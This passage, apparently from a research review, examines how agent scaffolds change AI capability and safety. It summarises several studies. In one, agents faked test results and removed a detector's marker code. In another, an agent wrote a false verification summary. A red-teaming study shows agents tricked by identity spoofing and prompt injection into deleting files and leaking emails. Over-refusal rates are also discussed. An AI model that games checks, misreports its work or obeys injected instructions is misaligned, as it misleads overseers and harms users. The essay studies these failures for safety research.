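These are differences between the best and worst scaffolds that people have tried. A tester who already uses a good scaffold will underestimate a model by less than this, but nobody knows how much a future scaffold would add. A careless choice of scaffold can probably hide 10 to 30 points of a model's ability on tasks like these.

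### Which models gain most

Starace hypothesized that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds. This was true on the easier tasks, where the gap between scaffolds, excluding broken runs, was 25 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 (the weakest model), 13 for Sonnet 4.6 and 3 for Opus 4.7 (the strongest). The hypothesis failed on the harder tasks, where the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points. One scaffold, which required the model to write a plan first, harmed Haiku most clearly. Haiku's accuracy with it on the easier tasks was 22.6%, 23 points lower than with its best scaffold.

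Hu and colleagues found a similar split between kinds of task. They compared mini-SWE-agent with OpenCode, a full coding product, on ten models. On 300 tasks that involved fixing known software bugs, OpenCode's advantage shrank from about 6 points for Qwen3-Max to 2.67 points for the stronger Qwen3.7-Max. The trend was less regular among the DeepSeek models, where the weakest gained little from OpenCode, those in the middle gained more, and the strongest gained only 0.6 points.

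On more open-ended work, such as rebuilding whole programs, the pattern reversed, and only the newer models consistently did better in OpenCode. Hu and colleagues suggest that fixing a bug follows a fairly fixed routine, which developers may have trained strong models to carry out. Open-ended work gives an elaborate scaffold more to organise, but the model has to be good enough to use the scaffold.

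In *Harness-Zero*, Ye, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that a more complex scaffold can lower a small model's scores. They tested Qwen3.5-9B, which has about 9 billion parameters, in four scaffolds and averaged its scores on spreadsheet tasks, on AppWorld (which simulates everyday apps) and on a chemistry test that asks which starting materials would make a given product. The model scored 23.3% with a minimal scaffold and a single tool, 20.5% in DeepAgents, a general-purpose scaffold, and 15.9% in Claude Code, another general-purpose scaffold. Ye and colleagues think that the long prompts and many tools overwhelmed a model of this size.

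Qwen3.5-9B scored 41.7% in the fourth scaffold, which a stronger model had adapted to these tasks over several rounds. Ye and colleagues then tested two much stronger models in the same scaffold. The table gives each model's success rate in the minimal scaffold and then in the adapted one.

| Model | Spreadsheets | AppWorld | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 31.0% → 39.0% | 26.8% → 48.2% | 12.0% → 38.0% |
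| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 76.0% → 77.0% | 75.0% → 91.1% | 31.0% → 56.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% → 84.0% | 96.4% → 94.6% | 50.0% → 66.0% |

On average, the small model gained 18 points, DeepSeek-V4-Pro 14 and Sol 5. The comparison slightly favours the small model because the scaffold had been developed around it, but it still ended up far behind the other two on spreadsheets and AppWorld. It overtook a stronger model that was using the minimal scaffold only in chemistry, where it scored 38% against DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 31%. For chemistry, the scaffold supplied rules about reactions and a way to check whether an answer was valid.

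Tests of the smallest models don't settle the question either. Wang and Huang found differences of 0.56 to 0.82 between the best and worst scaffolds at every size from 0.75 to 4.7 billion parameters. But whether the difference rose, fell or peaked as model size increased depended on which scaffolds they compared. To establish a trend, they would have needed harder tasks and more than one model family at each size. They also built Mingbird, the scaffold that came first at every size. In their main set of runs, the smallest model scored 0.664 in Mingbird, slightly more than a model six times larger scored in OpenCode. When they repeated the small model's runs with the same setup, it scored 0.503 and then 0.431.

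Very strong models can also gain a great deal from a different scaffold. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation tested OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on ARC-AGI-3, the foundation's set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. According to its report, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% in the scaffold that the foundation uses for all companies' models. On the same day, it scored 99.9% in a scaffold that used OpenAI's own features for managing context. The 37-point difference is larger than any in Starace's study.

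Most of these results make sense if a model benefits from a scaffold only when it has room to improve on the task and enough ability to use the scaffold. Strong models have little room to improve on easy tasks but plenty on hard ones. Very weak models have room to improve on every task but can't always follow the scaffold. So the premise holds for weak models mainly when somebody has fitted the scaffold to the model and the task, and putting a small model into a popular coding product may only make it perform worse.

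### Scaffolds that stronger models write

People would need a long time to fit a scaffold to each weak model and task, but strong models can now do much of this work. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had strong models write scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, on four theory-of-mind tests. The questions in these tests are about what the characters in a story know, believe or want, such as whether someone who left the room still thinks the keys are in the drawer. Each strong model received 5% of the questions with their answers, wrote a scaffold and revised it a few times. Qian and colleagues then ran the scaffold on 3,900 questions.

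GPT-5.4-mini scored 49% without a scaffold, 76% on average across 57 scaffolds, and 91% with the best one, which GPT-5.5 had written. The larger GPT-5.4 scored 62% without a scaffold, so on these tests a good scaffold raised the score more than a better model did. Scaffolds that GPT-5.4-mini wrote for itself also helped, raising its average to 68%.

Here the weaker model clearly gained more. With the same five models writing the scaffolds, GPT-5.4-mini improved by 26 points, while Gemini-3.5-flash, which started at 76%, improved by 11. Scaffolds from each of the five also made Gemini worse on at least one of the four tests, usually one where it was already doing well.

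However, the small model often contributed little to the answers. Many scaffolds contained ordinary code that worked out the answer, and scaffolds whose code answered more of the questions tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.72. In one scaffold by Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 88%, code answered practically every question. Opus had worked out in advance how to answer this type of question and written the method into the scaffold. This is close to Cotton-Barratt's thought experiment about a scaffold that leaves the model almost nothing to do.

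That was possible because the questions followed patterns, and the gains were smaller where code couldn't capture the pattern. On the hardest stories, with four layers of beliefs about other people's beliefs, the best scaffolds reached about 70%. Real tasks are mostly less regular than test questions, so the jump from 49% to 91% is probably a poor guide to how much a scaffold would help a weak agent with office work.

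These results make it less reassuring to learn that a system is built on a less capable model. A strong model may have supplied much of the system's ability by writing its scaffold, and the scaffold is a set of files that anyone can copy and run without access to the model that wrote it.

### A scaffold that rewrote itself

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) went a step further in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. They built a coding agent that could edit its own scaffold while the model underneath stayed fixed. The process began with one simple agent and repeated these steps 80 times:

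1. The system picks an agent from an archive of earlier versions.
2. A model reads records of that agent's failed tasks and proposes an improvement.
3. The agent changes its own code to make the improvement.
4. The system tests the new version on coding tasks and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

The archive keeps versions that score worse than their parents too, since a poor version can lead to a good one later.

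The best agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. Most of the improvements were the ordinary techniques described above, such as better tools for viewing and editing files, and making several attempts and choosing among them. On SWE-bench the agent used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model that Anthropic had released in 2024, without any further training.

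Zhang and colleagues also reported reward hacking. Some agents wrote text that looked like the output of a test they had never run, then carried on as if the test had passed. The researchers tried to remove this behaviour using the same process, with a detector that looked for special markers in the agent's logs. One version got a perfect score by removing the code that wrote the markers, although it had been instructed not to change them. It still invented test results, but the detector no longer caught them. The researchers noticed because they had a record of every change.

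This is one case in a contained experiment, but it suggests a risk in improving scaffolds automatically. The process kept whatever raised the score, and a scaffold includes the logs and checks that people use to see what an agent is doing, so the process could keep changes that weaken them.

### Turning a gain into time

The argument is about what comes first, so it helps to express a scaffold's gain as a length of time. Suppose the capability of the best models, on some suitable scale, doubles every *d* months. After *t* months it has grown by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*). If a scaffold multiplies a model's capability by *g*, its lead *L* is the time that models without the scaffold need to grow by the same factor:

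2^(*L*/*d*) = *g*, so *L* = *d* × log₂(*g*)

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) estimates that METR's time horizon doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, a scaffold that doubles the length of task a model can complete is equivalent to four months of progress. A 1.3-fold gain is equivalent to about six and a half weeks, and a fourfold gain to eight months.

These figures are only illustrations. They assume that progress is steady, that the scaffold multiplies every model's capability by the same factor, and that the scale has no upper limit. The scores from the experiments above can't be used in this calculation because accuracy can't go above 100%. Opus 4.7's rise from 56% to 84%, for example, doesn't mean that the scaffold multiplied its capability by 1.5.

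The gain from a scaffold can also be compared directly with the gain from a newer model. On the public leaderboard for SWE-bench Verified, which Hu and colleagues analysed, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 52.8% in mini-SWE-agent and 66.4% in a more elaborate scaffold called OpenHands. Its successor, Claude 4 Sonnet, scored 64.9% in mini-SWE-agent. Anthropic released the two models about three months apart, in February and May 2025, so for this pair of models on this benchmark, the better scaffold was worth at least three months of model progress.

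But Claude 4 Sonnet scored 70.4% in OpenHands, and this is the usual problem for weak models: people can put the stronger model in the good scaffold as well. If a scaffold multiplies the weak model's capability by *g_w* and the strong model's by *g_s*, the weak model catches up only if

*d* × log₂(*g_w*/*g_s*)

is at least as long as the time by which it is behind. With a four-month doubling, a model that is a year behind would have to gain eight times as much from its scaffold as the strong model does. None of these experiments comes close to showing an advantage of that size across many kinds of task. A scaffold can plausibly put a system a few months ahead of the best model without one. To overtake the best model in an equally good scaffold, a much weaker model would need a narrow task that suits it, or a situation in which nobody has given the stronger model the same tools and access.

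Even the lead over models without a scaffold may not last, because developers can train a scaffold's benefits into a model. Ye and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol correct Qwen3.5-9B's actions one at a time, using the adapted scaffold as a guide, and then trained the small model on the corrected runs. It then scored 44.3% in the minimal scaffold, slightly more than the 41.7% it had scored with the adapted scaffold before the training. Anyone could use the same method to release a small open-weight model that doesn't need the adapted scaffold.

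## Why safety measured on a model may not hold for the system

The second premise of the argument is that tests and safeguards are mostly applied to models, so they miss much of what a scaffold adds. This would matter little if a model that behaves safely in a test also behaved safely in every system built on it. Experimental results on this seem mixed. In one large study, two common scaffolds hardly changed the models' safety scores. In another, agents with real tools behaved unsafely in about half or more of the risky situations they reached.

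### What a refusal can cover

A model refuses a request based on the text in its prompt, but whether the request is harmful may depend on things outside that text.

Suppose a firm's assistant splits a job among three agents. One lists the employees who will be away next week, which an office manager might need for a rota. Another looks up employees' home addresses, which payroll might need for tax forms. The third joins the two tables by employee number, without labels to show what the other columns contain. Each agent would pass a test of its own task, but together they produce a list of homes that are likely to be empty next week.

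More generally, agent *i* receives a request *x_i* and context *c_i*, and returns an output *y_i*. A test of that agent can use only these three, but the harm depends on all the outputs *y_1* to *y_n* together and on what somebody does with them. More safety training for each agent wouldn't solve this, because the agents lack information rather than good judgement. Showing the third agent the column names or the original request would help.

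Scaffolds often split tasks to keep prompts short. The blog post *Will LLM alignment scale to general AI alignment?* (2025) points out that the shorter context may leave out the information that would have led a well-behaved model to object. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) found in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* that people can misuse models in combination even when each model is safe on its own.

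Missing context can also mislead a single agent. An agent told to "empty this folder" may not know whether the folder holds temporary files or the only copy of a customer database. Even a model that answers sensibly about such a case in a chat may produce the delete command when a scaffold prompts it for the next action.

The blog post also gives a reason for optimism. A model that divides the work well probably needs a broad view of the task, so if it has had good safety training, it can refuse on behalf of the whole system. This fails if a person divides the work, or if the dividing model has no such training. But systems built only on weak models have some protection, because a weak model may not plan well enough to divide a harmful task into harmless pieces.

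### The same questions with and without a scaffold

Like the proof about pairs of agents, this reasoning shows that safety can fail to carry over, but not how often it does. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested this by giving the same questions to the same models with and without scaffolds, and registered the main hypotheses before collecting the data. The study used six leading models in their versions of February 2026, and four sets of questions:

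- BBQ, which tests for social bias. Some of its passages don't contain the answer, and the model should then say so instead of relying on a stereotype.
- TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.
- A sycophancy test, in which a user expresses a strong opinion and the model should not simply agree.
- A mixture of XSTest and OR-Bench, which checks that a model refuses harmful requests without also refusing harmless ones that sound harmful.

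Each model answered every question directly and in three scaffolds. The first was a ReAct loop with a calculator, a scratchpad and a tool for searching the prompt. In the second, a critic (the same model with different instructions) reviewed the answer, and the model could then revise it once. In the third, called map-reduce, the model split the question into sub-questions and answered each separately. A final call received those answers along with the original question. After exclusions, 60,112 scored responses remained.

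When asked directly, the models gave a safe response 75.9% of the time, compared with 75.1% in the ReAct loop and 75.0% with the critic. Both differences were statistically significant but fell within the two-point margin that Gringras had set in advance as too small to matter. Map-reduce lowered the figure to 68.6%, a drop of 7.3 points (95% confidence interval 6.4 to 8.1). On this mix of questions, that is about one extra unsafe response in every 14.

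### Lost answer options

The 7.3-point drop does not mean that map-reduce made the models less well-intentioned, because three of the four tests are multiple choice and the model usually left out the answer options when it wrote the sub-questions. In a sample of prompts, Gringras found signs of the options in 75 of the 150 that went into the splitting step, but in only 8 of the 423 that came out.

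Putting the options back into every sub-question recovered about 60% of the loss in Gringras's check. The five models tested gave 854 safe answers out of 1,000 when asked directly, 681 with ordinary map-reduce and 784 with the options restored. Opus 4.6 recovered 91% of its loss and Llama 4 recovered none. The restored version also included an instruction to consider the options, so the check can't cleanly separate the effect of the format from other effects.

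The format of a question matters even without splitting. In a smaller experiment, five models answered the same questions in multiple-choice form and in their own words. When the options were removed, the share of safe answers rose from 33.7% to 53.3% on the sycophancy questions and from 94.3% to 99.2% on BBQ. Some of this increase may come from the scoring, since a program marked the multiple-choice answers and another model judged the open ones. But the least sycophantic model also changed, from GPT-5.2 in multiple choice to Opus 4.6 in open answers, so a company choosing a model for its product on this basis would pick a different one depending on the format.

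### Averages that hide opposite movements

Gringras reports that the choice of scaffold explained 0.5% of the variation in outcomes, while the choice of test explained 15.1%. The 0.5% figure is compatible with the 7.3-point drop, because most of the variation is between individual questions, so almost any change in a safety rate looks small by this measure. If a proportion *p* of all responses are safe, the total variance of these yes-or-no outcomes is *p*(1 − *p*), which is about 0.194 when *p* is 73.7%. The variance among the four averages (75.9%, 75.1%, 75.0% and 68.6%) is about 0.0009, or roughly 0.4% of the total. The choice of test explains much more because the tests differ greatly in difficulty.

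The averages also combine models that reacted very differently. The table shows each model's overall rate of safe responses when it answered directly, how much that rate changed under map-reduce, and how often the model resisted the user's opinion on the sycophancy questions.

| Model | Safe responses, direct | Change under map-reduce | Resisted the user's opinion, direct → map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
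| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | −15.5 points | 49.0% → 32.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | −15.1 points | 34.6% → 30.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | −6.9 points | 42.5% → 45.8% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | −6.1 points | 32.2% → 33.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.6% | +0.8 points | no usable data |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0% | +0.9 points | 11.0% → 29.8% |

In the same scaffold, Opus 4.6 got 16.8 points worse on sycophancy and Llama 4 got 18.8 points better. This may be because splitting a question into sub-questions can remove a harmful influence as well as useful context. Llama 4 resisted the user's view 35.8% of the time when the sub-questions didn't mention the user's politics, values or opinions, compared with 12.4% when they did. Opus 4.6 showed a similar gap, but its sub-questions mentioned these details about twice as often as Llama 4's. Gringras looked for this pattern only after seeing the results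 and does not claim it proves a cause.

The instructions inside a scaffold can matter more than its structure. In a further experiment, six models each went through the same four calls, with either mild or aggressive instructions to check for bias. The mild instructions changed each model's accuracy on BBQ by less than 4 points. The aggressive instructions lowered it for all six, by 2.3 to 22 points. In many of the new errors, the models were overcautious and replied that a passage did not contain the answer when it did. Aggressive instructions to check for misconceptions, however, raised all six models' scores on TruthfulQA.

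These results are strong evidence against the claim that scaffolds generally erode safety. They are also a reason to distrust any single safety score. Gringras estimated the reliability of a combined score at 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a confidence interval of 0 to 0.88. That interval is too wide to support a decision about releasing a model.

But the study tested bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and over-refusal, and none of the agents could do any damage. It left out dangerous capabilities and deception, and included no small models. Gringras also built the test software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models under test. Without Opus in the analysis, the map-reduce effect shrinks to 5.6 points but remains clear. One worrying result is that Llama 4 refused 83.2% of unsafe prompts under map-reduce, down from 94.4%.

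### Agents with real tools

*OpenAgentSafety* (Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues, 2025) tested agents' actions instead of their answers. The agents had a web browser, a command line, a file system and a way to message simulated colleagues, inside a sealed environment with copies of real office software. The 356 tasks cover risks such as deleting important files, exposing employees' personal details and authorising fraud. In some tasks, the user wants something harmful. In others, the request is innocent, but a colleague tries to manipulate the agent or the easiest way to do the job is unsafe.

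After each run, a program checked the final state of the environment for specific damage, such as a missing file or a leaked document. GPT-4.1 separately read the agent's reasoning and actions, and counted unsafe attempts even when they failed. Both scores cover only the runs in which the agent got far enough to encounter the risk.

| Model | Unsafe according to the judge | Damage found by the program | Never reached the risk |
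|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49% | 49% | 40% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 51% | 33% | 40% |
| GPT-5 | 53% | 52% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 62% | 32% | 46% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63% | 33% | 49% |
| GPT-4o | 66% | 33% | 45% |
| o3-mini | 73% | 32% | 43% |

Summaries of the study usually give the range in the first column, from 49% to 73%. As a share of all tasks, the judge's figures are lower, at about 30% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 41% for o3-mini. In many runs, the agent was safe only because it couldn't log in, navigate a website or download a file, and the run ended early.

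If an agent reaches the risk in a fraction *q* of tasks and behaves unsafely in a fraction *u* of those, the share of all tasks that go wrong is *qu*. For o3-mini, *q* is 0.57 and *u* is 0.73. If *u* stayed the same on the newly reached tasks, a better scaffold that raised *q* to 0.9 would increase the share of unsafe runs from 41% to about 65%. A safety score measured with a weak scaffold can therefore be too optimistic for the same reason that a capability score can be too low.

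The two scoring methods also give different rankings. The judge rated o3-mini the least safe model and Claude Sonnet 4 the safest. But the program found damage in about half of the relevant runs by Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, and in only about a third of those by each of the others. The newer models may have been better at completing what they started. If so, the weaker models were more likely to attempt harm but less able to carry it out, which makes it harder to say which would cause the first serious failure. Neither score is fully reliable. The program can't detect abusive messages, for example, and the judge rated some runs safe even though the agent had leaked a document.

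Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that agents built on popular models of 2024 and 2025 often acted unsafely. But they ran all seven models in the same scaffold, OpenHands, so the results don't show whether the models would have behaved more safely without one.

### Refusal as an action

A chat model can refuse by writing that it won't help. In an agent, the scaffold may require a command and may not offer one for refusing. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues, 2026) studies the effect of adding one. Its system, MOSAIC, has the agent make a plan, check it for safety if necessary, and then either use a tool or call a refusal tool that ends the task and records the reason.

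They used AgentHarm, a set of 440 harmful tasks with harmless counterparts that need the same tools. For example, one harmless task is to make a nature video and post it online, and its harmful counterpart is to make a fake video of two politicians and post it as real.

In a scaffold with no safety check or refusal tool, GPT-4o and GPT-5 refused none of the harmful tasks. With both added, GPT-4o refused 92% of them and GPT-5 refused 91%. The average harm score, where 0 means no harm, fell from 0.31 to 0.07 for GPT-4o and from 0.11 to 0.06 for GPT-5.

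The 0% refusal rates make the original scaffold look less safe than it was. In that scaffold, GPT-5 scored 0.68 on the harmless tasks but only 0.11 on the harmful ones, although the two kinds are about equally complex. It must have been holding back on many harmful tasks in ways that didn't count as refusals. The jump from 0% to 91% therefore comes partly from giving the model a new way to refuse that the researchers could count. GPT-4o's behaviour clearly did change, since its harm score fell by more than three-quarters.

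The refusal tool probably doesn't explain all of the increase in refusals either. Agarwal and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, with and without the separate safety check. It refused 87% of harmful tasks with both the tool and the check, but only 59% with the tool alone. The additions also made GPT-4o refuse 19% of harmless tasks and GPT-5 refuse 24%, when neither had refused any before. A company whose agent refused a fifth of ordinary work would be tempted to remove the check.

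Even so, this is good evidence that a scaffold can determine whether a model's safety training has any effect. The models did not change, so testing GPT-4o alone could not have shown which of the two agents a customer would get.

### Answers about behaviour and behaviour itself

In *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) object to tests that describe a situation in a few sentences and ask the model what it would do, or which action is right. Treating the answers as evidence about agents assumes that they carry over to the same model in a scaffold. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young give four reasons to doubt this.

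A model answering a safety questionnaire gets different inputs from an agent doing a job. The model might typically be asked whether it would secretly copy itself if its company were going to replace it tomorrow and it had access to the file system. A real agent in that position would see colleagues arranging lunch, a fire safety policy, some deployment files and a cheerful email about tomorrow's upgrade, and nobody would point out that it had a moral choice to make. The outputs also differ, because an agent builds a course of action from many small commands instead of choosing from a short list. It then has to respond to the results, while a questionnaire usually ends after one reply. Finally, the scaffold changes how the model reasons, by prompting it to plan and giving it memory.

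Andriushchenko and colleagues, who created the AgentHarm benchmark, found that models which usually refused harmful requests in a chat often carried out the same requests as agents. Kumar and colleagues reported similar results for agents that use a web browser. MacDiarmid and colleagues applied standard safety training to a misaligned model and found that it then behaved well in chat tests but not in agent tasks. This last result suggests that the gap comes from safety training, most of which rewards good replies to short prompts and gives a model little practice at behaving well as an agent.

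Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their evidence preliminary and the question open. Gringras's results support part of their case. If removing the answer options can change which model looks least sycophantic, the test isn't measuring a stable trait even within a chat, so it is unlikely to predict what an agent will do. But an invalid test can be wrong in either direction, so an agent may also behave better than its model's answers suggest.

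### Why the results differ

The studies' headline results conflict less than they appear to, partly because the studies measured different things. Gringras measured the effect of adding a scaffold, Vijayvargiya and colleagues measured how often agents behave unsafely, and Agarwal and colleagues compared one scaffold with another. The same model could have a 49% rate of unsafe behaviour and a scaffold effect of less than one point, if it would have made equally bad choices without the scaffold.

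Gringras's scaffolds also did little. The ReAct loop called the model a second time only if the model had used a tool, which happened in just 24% of the runs with usable records. In the rest, the model answered in a single call, much as it did without a scaffold, so it is unsurprising that safety barely changed. An agent that reads email and edits files has far more chances to encounter a manipulative message or do something irreversible.

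Both groups of studies found large effects when a scaffold changed which responses the model could give. Map-reduce usually removed the answer options from the sub-questions, and Agarwal and colleagues' original scaffold had no refusal action. A model's test results are probably a poor guide to any system that withholds information or choices the model had in the test. They may be a good guide if the system passes on the whole request unchanged and asks for the same kind of reply.

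The premise therefore holds only in a weaker form. Tests of a model alone miss important effects of the scaffold, but those effects can make a system safer as well as more dangerous. Developers could test and train their models in more scaffolds, but Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young point out that customers build their own, and good behaviour in one scaffold may not carry over to another.

There is little evidence on whether any of this is worse for less capable models. Agarwal and colleagues tested three small open-weight models, with 4 to 14 billion parameters. Before any extra training, these models refused 74% to 94% of AgentHarm's harmful tasks, so small models are not always easy to misuse. But Phi-4, which refused the most, also refused 43% of the harmless tasks. MOSAIC training reduced that to 19%, but Phi-4 then refused fewer harmful tasks too, and the success rate of attacks that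 put malicious instructions in its prompt rose from 19% to 28%.

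## How mistakes build up in agents that act

An agent's early mistakes can affect its later steps. If it misreads a file at step 3, it starts step 4 from the misreading, and by step 20 it may have changed several other files to match. A test that requires only a single answer ends before mistakes can build up this way.

### The chance of an error-free run

Suppose an agent takes *n* steps and gets each one right with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that it makes no mistakes is

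*p*^*n*

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 90% chance of completing 10 steps without a mistake, a 37% chance of completing 100 and less than a 1% chance of completing 500. Testing the same model on single answers would measure only the 99% accuracy. One mistake is enough to spoil the run, unlike with repeated attempts, where only one has to succeed.

Real agents don't follow the formula exactly, because they sometimes repair their mistakes and many mistakes don't matter. *Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 580 office tasks with simulated tools, such as looking up a customer's orders or booking a meeting. Claude Opus 4.5, one of the strongest models of late 2025, scored 82.3 out of 100 on tasks that needed one round of tool calls and 51.2 on tasks that needed seven. The formula would give 26% for seven rounds if each succeeded 82.3% of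 the time. Some failures probably don't multiply because they happen once per task, for example in writing the final answer. The figure for seven rounds may also be imprecise, because most of the tasks needed only one to three.

### Checkers with the same blind spots

Checking each step can greatly reduce errors. If the check catches a fraction *c* of mistakes and the agent corrects them, the error rate per step falls from 1 − *p* to (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*). For example, catching nine in ten mistakes cuts a 1% error rate to 0.1%, which raises the chance of an error-free run over 100 steps from 37% to about 90%.

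This assumes that the checker is equally likely to catch every mistake. Developers often use the same model, or a close relative, as both worker and checker. If the worker misreads 04/05 as 4 May because of something in its training, the checker will probably misread it too. Let *s* be the share of the worker's mistakes that the checker can't see at all. The remaining error rate per step is

(1 − *p*)(*s* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *c*))

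If *s* is one half, the chance of an error-free run is 58% instead of 90%. If *s* is 1, the chance falls back to 37%. With *s* at one half, adding a second copy of the checker raises the chance only from 58% to 60%, and no number of copies could raise it above 61%. A different kind of check, such as a program that looks at which files are on the disk, would help more.

Naik and colleagues tested a check of this kind. Before each tool call, Claude Sonnet 4.5 looked for bad arguments, skipped steps and needless calls, and could send the agent back to revise its plan. With the check, Opus 4.5 passed 30 of the 151 tasks it had previously failed, and failed 2 of the 429 it had previously passed. Sonnet 4.5 had also written the tasks and judged the results, so a mistake that it tends to overlook could have counted as a success. Human reviewers reduced this risk by examining every task, and they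 agreed with 56 of 60 sampled judgements. If a check caught only a fifth of mistakes at each step, the chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake would rise from 37% to just 45%.

### False records

A scaffold that puts an agent's notes back into its prompt makes old mistakes look like established facts. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent handling a building permit. According to a summary in the file, every inspection had passed, but the agent opened the original records and found that the building still needed another fire-safety inspection. A simulated user, eager to meet a deadline, told it not to turn this into a full review. The agent then wrote its own verification summary reporting no serious discrepancy, and closed the permit on the next turn.

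The agent had seen the correct information, but two documents now contained the false claim, and one of them was supposed to be a check. This took only three turns in a simulated office. In lasting memory, a false note could cause the same kind of error months later, like the outdated note about the folder "Old".

### Refusals that don't end the run

In *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) asked agents to delete a patient's record "just for fun". One agent replied that this would be unethical and illegal, but then read the database file several times and tried to run code that would remove the record. Yu and colleagues saw similar behaviour from several models, including Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o.

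The scaffold probably contributed to this. In one of the two set-ups, the agent wrote a short plan and then went straight into a loop of tool calls, so a refusal in the plan didn't end the run. A model's refusal has an effect only if the scaffold can act on it, as with the agents that gained a refusal tool in the MOSAIC experiments.

An agent with a harmless task also got stuck in the loop. It correctly calculated a company's average profit, then kept rereading the same file and repeating the calculation until it reached the ten-turn limit. Yu and colleagues used only four tasks. Their seven models, which also included Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, all date from 2024 or earlier. The study shows these failures can happen, but current models may behave differently.

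### Agents of Chaos

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week test in February 2026 in which twenty AI researchers tried to break six agents in a live laboratory environment. The agents ran in OpenClaw, the scaffold involved in the inbox deletion. Each agent had its own virtual machine, with an email account, persistent memory, the chat service Discord and an unrestricted command line. The agents could also edit their own instructions.

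Four of them (Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn) ran on Kimi K2.5, a strong open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The other two, Doug and Mira, ran on Claude Opus 4.6, one of the strongest models available at the time. Some of Doug and Mira's logged sessions took place before Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February, so those sessions may have used an earlier model. The study is therefore evidence about what scaffolds add to good models, and only indirectly about less capable ones.

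One of the worst failures happened because the scaffold didn't carry a warning from one channel to another. A researcher changed their Discord name to "Chris", the name of Ash's owner, and asked for privileged actions. Ash noticed that the permanent user ID was wrong and refused. The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same false name. The model was the same, but its prompt no longer included the earlier conversation, so Ash accepted the name, deleted the files that held its memory and configuration, and let the researcher reassign administrative access.

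In another case, Ash followed instructions from an outside document. A researcher persuaded it to help write a "constitution" for the Discord server and to store a link to the document in its memory. The researcher could still edit the document, and added "holidays" on which Ash should behave in certain ways. On one holiday, Ash emailed Flux to try to manipulate it into shutting down. Ash refused about half the time, but each time the researcher reworded the instructions until it complied. A list of "banned members" in the same document led Ash to remove people from the server, including Shapira.

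This was indirect prompt injection. Shapira and colleagues doubt that developers can fix the weakness the way they would fix an ordinary bug, because a model receives instructions and data as one stream of text.

The other failures were:

- Ash wiped its own email set-up to protect a secret for someone who wasn't its owner. It reported that it had deleted the secret, but the email was still on the provider's website.
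- Ash gave a non-owner a list of 124 emails and the full text of nine that had nothing to do with him.
- Jarvis refused to reveal its owner's Social Security number, then handed over the whole email that contained it.
- Ash and Flux replied to each other for about an hour, and Ash started two background scripts that had no stopping condition.
- Doug and Mira kept growing files of their exchanges with a non-owner, who then sent large attachments until the email server stopped working.
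- After Ash had named six researchers in a public post, one of them used its apology to extract bigger and bigger concessions. Ash agreed to leave the server and announced over a dozen times that it would stop replying, but it kept replying.
- Moonshot's service cut off Quinn's answers on politically sensitive subjects with an "unknown error".
- Ash emailed a false accusation to its whole contact list after Shapira had posed as its owner. This happened after the two weeks were over.

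One of the study's eleven cases was a success, although summaries often count all eleven as failures. In that case, Doug taught Mira to download research papers. Five other cases describe attacks that failed. An agent decoded a hidden message that would have spread to other agents, and refused to post it. Ash refused to forge an email's sender. Jarvis refused to alter stored emails directly, although it had disclosed their contents the day before.

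Doug and Mira also resisted a researcher who emailed them claiming to be their real owner and warning that an impostor controlled the owner's Discord account. They checked this claim by asking the owner on Discord, but an impostor in control of the account could have given the same reassuring answer, so the check could not detect the problem they had been warned about. They also took each other's agreement as confirmation, although both relied on the same account.

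In the last case, Doug warned Mira that a researcher was probing their files, and Mira promised to stop helping the researcher. Shapira and colleagues couldn't find this promise in Mira's memory files, so a later session might have started without it.

The agents were generally better at refusing requests that looked harmful than requests that looked routine. One agent, Ash, refused to forge an email, but two days later it destroyed its owner's access to email through Ash. A test made up of obviously harmful requests would have missed most of these failures.

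The study was designed to find weaknesses and can't show how often they occur. The researchers did not record every failed attack, and they tested different agents in different ways, so the number of failures can't be used to compare the two models. Shapira and colleagues released the first version on 23 February 2026. Their revised version adds that the set-up did not follow OpenClaw's security recommendations, which warn against giving untrusted people direct access to an agent's communication channels. Humans started most of the agents' actions, and the agents needed a lot of help to set up their email accounts. The agents could do real damage, but they were far from able to keep themselves running.

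### Weaker and stronger models

Naik and colleagues compared six models and concluded that stronger models tend to leave out necessary tool calls, while weaker ones choose the wrong tools or repeat calls that haven't worked. Their detailed results only partly support this. The table gives each model's overall score in LlamaIndex, one of their three scaffolds, and the percentage of its failures that were of each of the three most relevant types.

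| Model | Overall score | Left out a call | Wrong tool | Repeated a call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
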